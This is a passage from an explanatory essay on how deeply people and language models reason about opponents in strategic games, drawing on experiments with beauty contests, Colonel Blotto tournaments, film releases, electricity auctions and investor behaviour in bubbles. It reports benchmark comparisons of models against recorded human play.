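Strong players may also avoid equilibrium play when it would cost them money. In the centipede game, two players alternate, and each can either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. In equilibrium, the first player takes it immediately, which leaves both with little. Gill and Prowse describe a 2009 experiment by Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij in which 69 percent of the chess players who moved first ended the game immediately, including every grandmaster. When Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff repeated it in 2011 with similar players and stakes, only 4 percent did, and none of them were grandmasters.

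### The Colonel Blotto tournament

In the Colonel Blotto game, each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields without seeing the opponent's plan. Whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein ran a large online tournament, which they described in 2012 in *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*. Each entrant divided 120 troops among six battlefields. Each plan was played against every other entrant's plan, and the score was the total number of battlefields won.

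The natural starting point is to send 20 troops to each of the six battlefields. A player who expects this can abandon one battlefield and send 24 troops to each of the other five, which wins 5–1. A player who expects that plan can abandon two and send 30 to each of the other four, and so on. The table shows the results of concentrating troops further. The exact result against the previous plan depends on which battlefields the two players abandon.

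| Plan | Against 20 everywhere | Against the plan one row up |
|---|---|---|
| five battlefields with 24 | wins 5–1 | |
| four battlefields with 30 | wins 4–2 | wins 4–1 or 4–2 |
| three battlefields with 40 | draws 3–3 | wins 3–1 or 3–2, or draws 3–3 |
| two battlefields with 60 | loses 2–4 | wins 2–1, draws 2–2 or loses 2–3 |

Each step beats or draws with the plan it answers, except the last, which can lose to it. But each step also does worse against people who have not thought about the game at all, so the best plan depends on how many entrants stop at each step, as in a beauty contest.

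Arad and Rubinstein argue that people reason separately about several features of a plan, such as how many battlefields to strengthen and which last digit to use. Many people like round numbers, so 31 troops will often beat 30, and 32 will beat 31. One or two troops can also capture a battlefield that someone else has left empty. The plan 2, 31, 31, 31, 23 and 2 uses both ideas. It beats 20 everywhere by 4–2 and 30, 30, 30, 30, 0 and 0 by 5–1.

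The most successful plans in the tournament reflected two to three steps of reasoning on both of these features. Response times, and the same people's choices in a simpler game used to measure level-k reasoning, supported this interpretation. Every plan played against every other plan, so the high scores of this type are good evidence about which depth of reasoning worked well against these entrants. With so many entrants, luck must also have affected who finished first.

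### Films that critics do not see in advance

Outside the laboratory, nobody explains the rules, and researchers have to infer people's reasoning from their behavior. Film releases are an unusually clear case because studios sometimes release a film without showing it to critics first, which the industry calls a cold opening.

In theory, studios should gain nothing from this. Suppose film quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and moviegoers assume that an unreviewed film is average, at 50. Studios would then hide every film below 50, and the average hidden film would be worth 25. Once moviegoers realise this, studios would hide only films below 25, which lowers the average to 12.5. The expected quality of an unreviewed film halves at each step, as the numbers do in a beauty contest with p = 1/2, until only the worst films go unreviewed.

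Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested whether film studios profit from moviegoers' limited reasoning in *To Review or Not to Review?*, published in 2012, with data on 1,303 widely released films. They estimated that a cold opening, in which a studio releases a film without showing it to critics first, raised US box-office revenue by 10 to 30 percent compared with similar films that critics had reviewed. Audiences also tended to rate these films lower than expected. Both results fit the idea that some moviegoers do not take missing reviews as a sign of low quality.

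A rival explanation is that studios withheld from critics the films they already knew would sell well despite bad reviews, such as horror films with a loyal audience. The researchers could adjust only for features they could measure. But an earlier version of the study, with 856 films, found no such increase in foreign markets or DVD sales, where reviews were usually available by the time people bought. This is hard to explain if the films were just more popular than they looked.

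If the estimate is right, the studios also earned less than they could have, because they continued to show most films to critics. They may have overestimated how suspicious moviegoers would be.

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reproduced the basic effect in a laboratory, where neither genre nor marketing could explain it. One player saw a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. The informed players earned more when the guess was high, and they usually hid low numbers. Their beliefs about the guesses were accurate on average, but the guessers were not suspicious enough of silence.

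### Power companies and telephone companies

Electricity auctions allow a closer measurement because researchers can estimate what each power plant costs to run. In the Texas market, firms submitted schedules stating how much extra power they would supply at each price. In *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (2008), Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller compared these schedules with the ones that would have been most profitable. Firms with a lot at stake came close to the most profitable schedules. Smaller firms submitted schedules that were much too steep, offering little extra power even at prices well above their costs.

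In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (2019), Hortaçsu, Puller, Fernando Luco and Dongni Zhu fitted a cognitive hierarchy model to bids in this market. They assumed that a level-0 firm offers a fixed quantity whatever the price. A firm that expects such rivals believes it can move the price a great deal by holding back power, so its own offer also changes little with price. Firms that expect more responsive rivals increase their offers more as the price rises. The researchers found that firms differed widely in strategic depth and that larger firms generally reasoned further. Their simulations suggest that a merger can make the market more efficient if the more sophisticated firm takes over the other's bidding.

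The main difficulty in interpreting this is firm size. A large firm earns more from each improvement in its bids, so it has more reason to pay for a skilled trading team. A small firm may bid poorly because it sensibly decided not to spend money on improvements that would earn little. Its poor bids lose money whatever the reason, but they don't show that its managers were incapable of reasoning further.

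Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao found a more direct link between ability and success in *Who Thinks about the Competition?* (2011). They studied which local telephone markets new companies entered after the United States opened them to competition in 1996. More experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors. Estimates of how well each manager anticipated rivals' decisions predicted later success in data not used to fit the model. The differences narrowed after weaker companies failed, so the advantage may be greatest when a market is new.

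### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Keynes argued that an investor should care what the market will pay for a share in three months, even if its true worth is different. In the late 1990s, for example, an investor who thought technology shares were too expensive could bet against them, stay out, or buy them and try to sell before everyone else did.

*Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, 2004) examines the holdings of 53 hedge fund managers, using the quarterly reports that large US investors must file. (Stefan Nagel is not the Nagel who ran the beauty contests.) The funds held a larger proportion of their portfolios in technology shares than the market as a whole. Their exposure, relative to the market, peaked in September 1999, about six months before prices did. They also tended to sell individual shares before those shares fell. The technology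 shares they held beat comparable shares by about 4.5 percent a quarter.

The filings do not include bets against shares, which could have cancelled out some of the holdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel checked the funds' overall returns and found that the funds had been exposed to technology shares. Managers may also have sold at the right time because they had better information about particular companies. This is harder to rule out, because their trading record would look the same as if they had timed the crowd's mood well.

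Recognizing that technology shares were overpriced was not enough to make a profit. Julian Robertson's Tiger Management, one of the largest hedge funds, refused to buy them. Its clients withdrew their money as prices kept rising, and in March 2000, the month the market peaked, Robertson announced that he was closing the fund.

John Griffin, Jeffrey Harris, Tao Shu and Selim Topaloglu examined a wider range of investors in *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) and also found that hedge funds bought aggressively as prices rose. When prices turned in March 2000, many kinds of institutions sold while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought more. The losses therefore fell partly on people who were slow to see that others were selling.

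*Wealth Redistribution in Bubbles and Crashes* (Li An, Dong Lou and Donghui Shi, 2022) uses account records from the Chinese stock market's boom and crash of 2014–15 to measure how much investors gained and lost. Through active trading, the 0.5 percent of households with the largest accounts gained about 250 billion yuan, while the smallest 85 percent lost about as much, roughly 30 percent of each group's initial account value. In the calmer two and a half years before the boom, the difference in returns between the largest and smallest accounts was only about 3 to 5 percent. The researchers attribute much of the transfer to differences in investment skill, but wealthy investors may also have had better connections and advice.

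## Language models playing guessing and allocation games with people

General-purpose language models can explain the beauty contest and its equilibrium, but to win they must estimate how far the other players will reason. Some models' average guesses came within about a point of the number that would have won among real students, while others guessed close to 0 and would have lost. In an allocation game with about 200 people, the four best models did better than the average person, but no model reached the top ten. The newest models in these studies date from July 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

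### Guesses closer to the equilibrium

In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play the first round of beauty contests that other researchers had already run with people. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered 50 times in each of 16 versions of the game. The prompt stated the rules and described the opponents, for example as undergraduates from various faculties.

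The models usually chose lower numbers than people had. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that the models played with more sophistication than people and tended to see their opponents as more sophisticated than human players do. But a player has to guess below the crowd's average to win, so the winning number is a better standard than the average. The table compares the models' average guesses in four versions with 18 players to the human average and to the winning number, which is p times the human average.

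| Opponents | Human average | Winning number | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, p = 1/2 | 27.1 | 13.5 | 12.7 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| Students, p = 2/3 | 36.7 | 24.5 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 22.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| First-year economics students, p = 2/3 | 29.3 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audiences, p = 2/3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |

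Eleven of the 20 model averages are below the winning number and nine are above it, so as a group these models did not consistently reason too far. Claude Sonnet 4 missed by about 3 points on average, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini by 5 to 6, and Llama by 12. Llama made the same mistake as the *Spektrum* readers who worked out the equilibrium and chose it. Across all 16 versions, about 60 percent of its explanations followed the reasoning all the way to 0.

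All five models chose lower numbers against more sophisticated opponents, but some adjusted their guesses too little or too much. The winning number was about 7 lower among conference audiences than among first-year students. Claude's and GPT-4o's guesses fell by 5 or 6, GPT-4o mini's by 2 and Gemini's by 16.

Larger models also came closer to the equilibrium, but that didn't necessarily bring them closer to winning. In the version where 24.5 would have won, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters averaged 34.1, about 10 too high, and one with 405 billion averaged 17.7, about 7 too low.

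The prompt makes these results harder to interpret. The researchers told each model that it had the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents, so a model might have been imitating a student instead of trying to beat one. They also didn't mention a prize. Small changes in wording changed some models' guesses. When the researchers replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess against the students with p = 2/3 rose from 22 to 34.

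None of the models' explanations included the fact that 0 cannot lose in a two-player contest. Most people also miss this, and the mistake is in their reasoning rather than in their prediction of the opponent. Against first-year students in that game, the models' guesses averaged between 19 and 26.

In other tests, models have taken fewer steps of reasoning than people. The agents in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* took between zero and one step, fewer than people in earlier experiments. The numbers they chose also moved towards the equilibrium when they played repeatedly.

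### Playing against recorded crowds

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models can beat people, using records from MobLab, an online platform for economics games. A model saw the earlier rounds of a real beauty contest with p = 2/3, including each round's average, and chose a whole number for the next round. It won if its number was closest to the target compared with the recorded human choices. The researchers tested 20 models on 1,000 cases. The table shows some of the results.

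| Model | Contests won |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6% |
| Centaur-70B | 4% |

Huang and colleagues take the top score of 17 percent as a sign that the test is still hard for leading models, but they do not say how many people were in each group. In a group of six, equally skilled players would each win about 17 percent of the time, so the best models would be no better than the average person. In a group of 20, they would each win 5 percent of the time, so the same score would be more than three times the average person's. Without the group sizes, readers cannot tell from the test whether any model has an advantage over people.

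The scores show differences between models. With 1,000 cases, the standard error on each score is about one percentage point, so Claude Opus 5's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be luck, but the top four models are too close to rank reliably.

The newer GPT models won less often than GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason at length before it answers. A possible explanation comes from a separate task, in which Huang and colleagues had each model make the first-round choice in a beauty contest many times. They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far each model's answers were from people's. This is the average amount by which one set of answers would have to move to match the other.

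GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra both scored 35.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.7, compared with 25.1 for GPT-4.1 and 19.1 for Claude Opus 5. A model that always chose 0 would get a score equal to the average human guess, which is commonly about 35 in the first round. The newer GPT models therefore probably chose 0, or very close to it, nearly every time. If they also leaned towards 0 after seeing earlier rounds, they would often have guessed too low.

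### The average person and the spread of people

Across nine tasks in the same benchmark, Claude Opus 5 predicted people's average answers most accurately, with a typical error of about a quarter of the human standard deviation. But its answers varied only 53 percent as much as people's, and those of the other leading general-purpose models varied 54 to 70 percent as much. Six of the nine tasks involve surveys or personality scores, so these figures are only a rough guide to how well models predict people's play in games.

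A forecaster who underestimates the spread in a beauty contest is likely to guess too low. Numbers cannot go below 0, so most of the people missing from the forecast will be those who choose high numbers. In the earlier example, 80 people name 22.2 and 20 name 100, so the target is 25.2. A forecaster who predicts the typical player correctly but forgets the 20 careless ones expects a target of 14.8.

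Centaur-70B, a model trained on the results of psychology experiments, reproduced 93 percent of the human variation but won only 4 percent of the beauty contests. Imitating people well doesn't make a model good at beating them, because a perfect imitator would choose numbers as varied as theirs and win no more often than the average person.

Models also seem to contain more information about people than they use when they play. Huang and colleagues asked them to estimate the probabilities of the full range of human choices in a single answer. In the single-round games, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate was off by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, while its own choices differed from people's by 24.9. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 5.4 and 21.3. A model that first estimated the likely guesses and then calculated the best response might win more beauty contests than one that just picks a number, but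 the benchmark does not test this.

In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and three other models overestimated people's rationality in a simpler setting, choices between gambles. The models expected people to choose the option with the higher average payoff more consistently than they do. Those models are old, but the GPT-5.6 results suggest that newer models can still play as if their opponents were more rational than they are, even when the models can describe those opponents fairly accurately.

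### Reasoning, recall or extending a trend

A model that works out its guess from the situation should be able to adjust when the other players change, but one that recalls a standard answer or continues a pattern will do well only while the situation stays familiar.

Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that models recall their answers. He tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all small by current standards. In a one-round beauty contest with p = 2/3, each model kept giving the same one or two numbers, whereas people's choices spread across several levels of reasoning. Making a model's output more random scattered its guesses around the same number but did not produce the mix of levels seen in a group of people.

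The largest model almost always chose 44.44, which is 100 × (2/3)², or two steps down from the highest possible number. The model with 3 billion parameters averaged about 0.9 when Teo stored its weights at low precision and about 44.5 at higher precision. A change in storage shouldn't alter how deeply a player thinks about other people, so the number a model chooses is weak evidence of how deeply it reasons.

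Teo also ran a public goods game over ten rounds. Each of four players has 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a common fund pays 0.4 tokens to each player. People usually start by contributing about half and then cut back, by 0.91 tokens a round in the data he used. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. When he told the largest model what the others would contribute on average, it responded about as strongly as many people do, even though it did not revise its play over the rounds as people do.

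He calls this static level-k play, meaning that training fixes the model's level for each kind of game. The evidence that models stay at one level comes only from the public goods game, since they played the beauty contest only once.

Teo (2026) proposes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models can avoid the errors people make through limited calculation, because training text contains worked solutions to famous games and models can retrieve them. He cites 15 studies in which models were mostly fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. The theory is still untested, and it doesn't easily explain why the models in *Strategizing with AI* failed to solve the two-player beauty contest, since researchers have published that solution too. The models may have recalled the more famous version for larger groups.

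Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested whether models that improve with experience are reasoning about other players or just extending a trend. They had 50 agents, all running the same model, decide in each of six rounds whether to join a project. An agent that joins earns

θ + βN − p

where θ is its private value, N is the number who join, β is how much each participant adds, and p is a publicly announced cost. Whether joining pays therefore depends on how many others join. In equilibrium, the decision depends only on the current cost, so the order in which the costs appear should make no difference.

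The researchers used the same six costs in different orders, with steady rises or falls in some sessions and jumps between high and low in others. With GPT-5 and a β of 0.25, three rounds of history cut the typical error from 6.2 participants to 0.8 when costs rose steadily. In one of the jumping sequences, the error fell only from 15.9 to 7.3. With a β of 0.75, the error fell from 11.1 to 5.6 when costs rose steadily and from 18.7 to 14.2 in the jumping sequence. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly extend trends.

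Their own results weaken this conclusion. In the other jumping sequence, with the lower β, history cut the error from 17.2 to 3.3, by about the same proportion as under a steady trend. The standard of comparison is also questionable, because a player can safely ignore history only if the others play the equilibrium. These agents did not, so their past participation was useful evidence about what they would do next. Similarly, a player in a beauty contest who ignored the last round's average would usually lose. The experiment had no human players, so it does not measure how well GPT-5 learns about people.

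### The Colonel Blotto tournaments of 2025

In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in a version of the Colonel Blotto game where players divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever wins more states wins the match, so a 5–4 win counts as much as a 9–0 win, unlike in Arad and Rubinstein's tournament.

People submitted plans until early November 2025, and every plan in a tournament played every other. The first tournament had 205 valid human plans and none from models. The second had 207 human plans and a few from models, and the third had 207 each from people and models. The 26 models in the third tournament ranged from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Human plans took the top ten places in all three tournaments. One plan, which sent 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states, came first in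 the first two tournaments and fourth in the third.

The researchers measured depth of reasoning by the number of states that received more than 11 trips, since an equal split gives each state about 11. As in Arad and Rubinstein's tournament, a player gives up one more state with each further step to strengthen the others. The table gives the results for the third tournament. Its last column shows how many more match points human plans earned than those at level 0, after adjusting for the entrants' age, education and other characteristics.

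| Level | States with more than 11 trips | Human plans | Model plans | Extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.8% | 27.1% | – |
| 1 | 8 | 1.4% | 5.8% | −1.9 |
| 2 | 7 | 5.8% | 3.9% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 6 | 9.2% | 3.9% | 8.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 48.3% | 18.8% | 43.9 |
| 5 or more | 2 to 4 | 26.5% | 13.0% | −0.8 |

Only the gain at level 4 is statistically significant. Greater depth helped only at that level because of the game's rules. A player needs five of the nine states to win a match, so a plan can give up four. A plan with six or seven strong states beats an equal split but usually loses to the many plans that concentrated on five. A plan with only four strong states must win a fifth elsewhere. The best plans also sent a few trips to most of the weak states.

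The models relied much more than people did on equal or nearly equal splits. The table implies that about 27 percent of model plans gave no state more than 11 trips, compared with 2 percent of human plans. These plans must also have been close to the equal split, or have left many trips unused. Of the numbers that models chose, 43 percent ended in 1, as 11 does, compared with 18.5 percent of those that people chose.

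Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people outperform language models, which is true on average, but the average includes some very weak models. Each pair of plans played one match worth one point, so the 414 plans in the third tournament shared 85,491 points. Given that total, the published scores for each model imply that the average model plan earned about 175 points and the average human plan about 238. Gemini 2.5 Pro (294), Grok 4 (291), GPT-5 (277) and o3 (268) all averaged more than the human plans did. The winning plan earned 357 points, and the tenth-place plan earned 340.

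The human entrants were probably better at this than most people. The researchers advertised through YouTube and their own social networks, and most entrants had a background in science, technology, mathematics or economics. The best of 207 varied human plans was also more likely to stand out than the best of the eight to ten plans from each leading model.

### How people play when they know they face an AI

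Entrants in the Blotto tournaments knew when models would take part and could submit a different plan each time, but most changed their plans only slightly. They may have had little reason to do more, because a good plan with five strong states already beats an equal split of 11 trips per state. Sending 12 trips to each of eight states would win 8–1 instead of 5–4, but the win would be worth the same.

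In a beauty contest, people who think an AI reasons further than they do can respond by choosing a lower number. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, tested whether people do this with 72 students in April 2024. Each student played a three-player contest with p = 2/3 and a £3 prize, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students didn't learn any results until the end.

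The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Half chose a lower number against the models, by an average of 18 points, and 38 percent chose a higher one, by an average of 7. The number who chose 0 rose from three (4.2 percent) to 11 (15.3 percent). Six of the 11 explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize.

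Both models had chosen 50. Claude reasoned that 50 was a sensible guess at two thirds of the average, and ChatGPT confused the contest with the centipede game. The students who chose 0 had therefore greatly overrated their opponents, but they still won, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. Against four or more such opponents, 0 would have lost.

The main objection to this experiment is that every student played against people first, so some may have chosen lower numbers later simply because they had thought about the game for longer. Barak and Costa-Gomes reply that in three of the four sessions, the comparable game against people came fourth or fifth in a series of six, after most of this learning should have happened. When they left out the other session, the difference in averages shrank from 6 points to 4.1, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.153).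 The share choosing 0 still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent, but with only 54 students the evidence is weak (p = 0.066).

Their reply also leaves open whether some students reasoned further because, between the two games, they all had to predict what other participants would choose. Having half the students play against the models first would have settled the question.

Di Cagno and Lin (2025) give some independent support in *How do individuals interact with AI advisor in strategic reasoning?* In their beauty contest, people who faced opponents guided by an AI overestimated the AI's abilities and reasoned further themselves.

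If people do play differently against an AI, a program that predicts their choices from records of people playing each other will make errors. In the three-player contest, a program that predicted 29 for both opponents would choose 16.6. If the opponents lowered their numbers to 23 because they knew they were playing an AI, the best response would be 13.1. An error of that size could lose a close contest, and a test against recorded human play, such as BehaviorBench, would not detect it.
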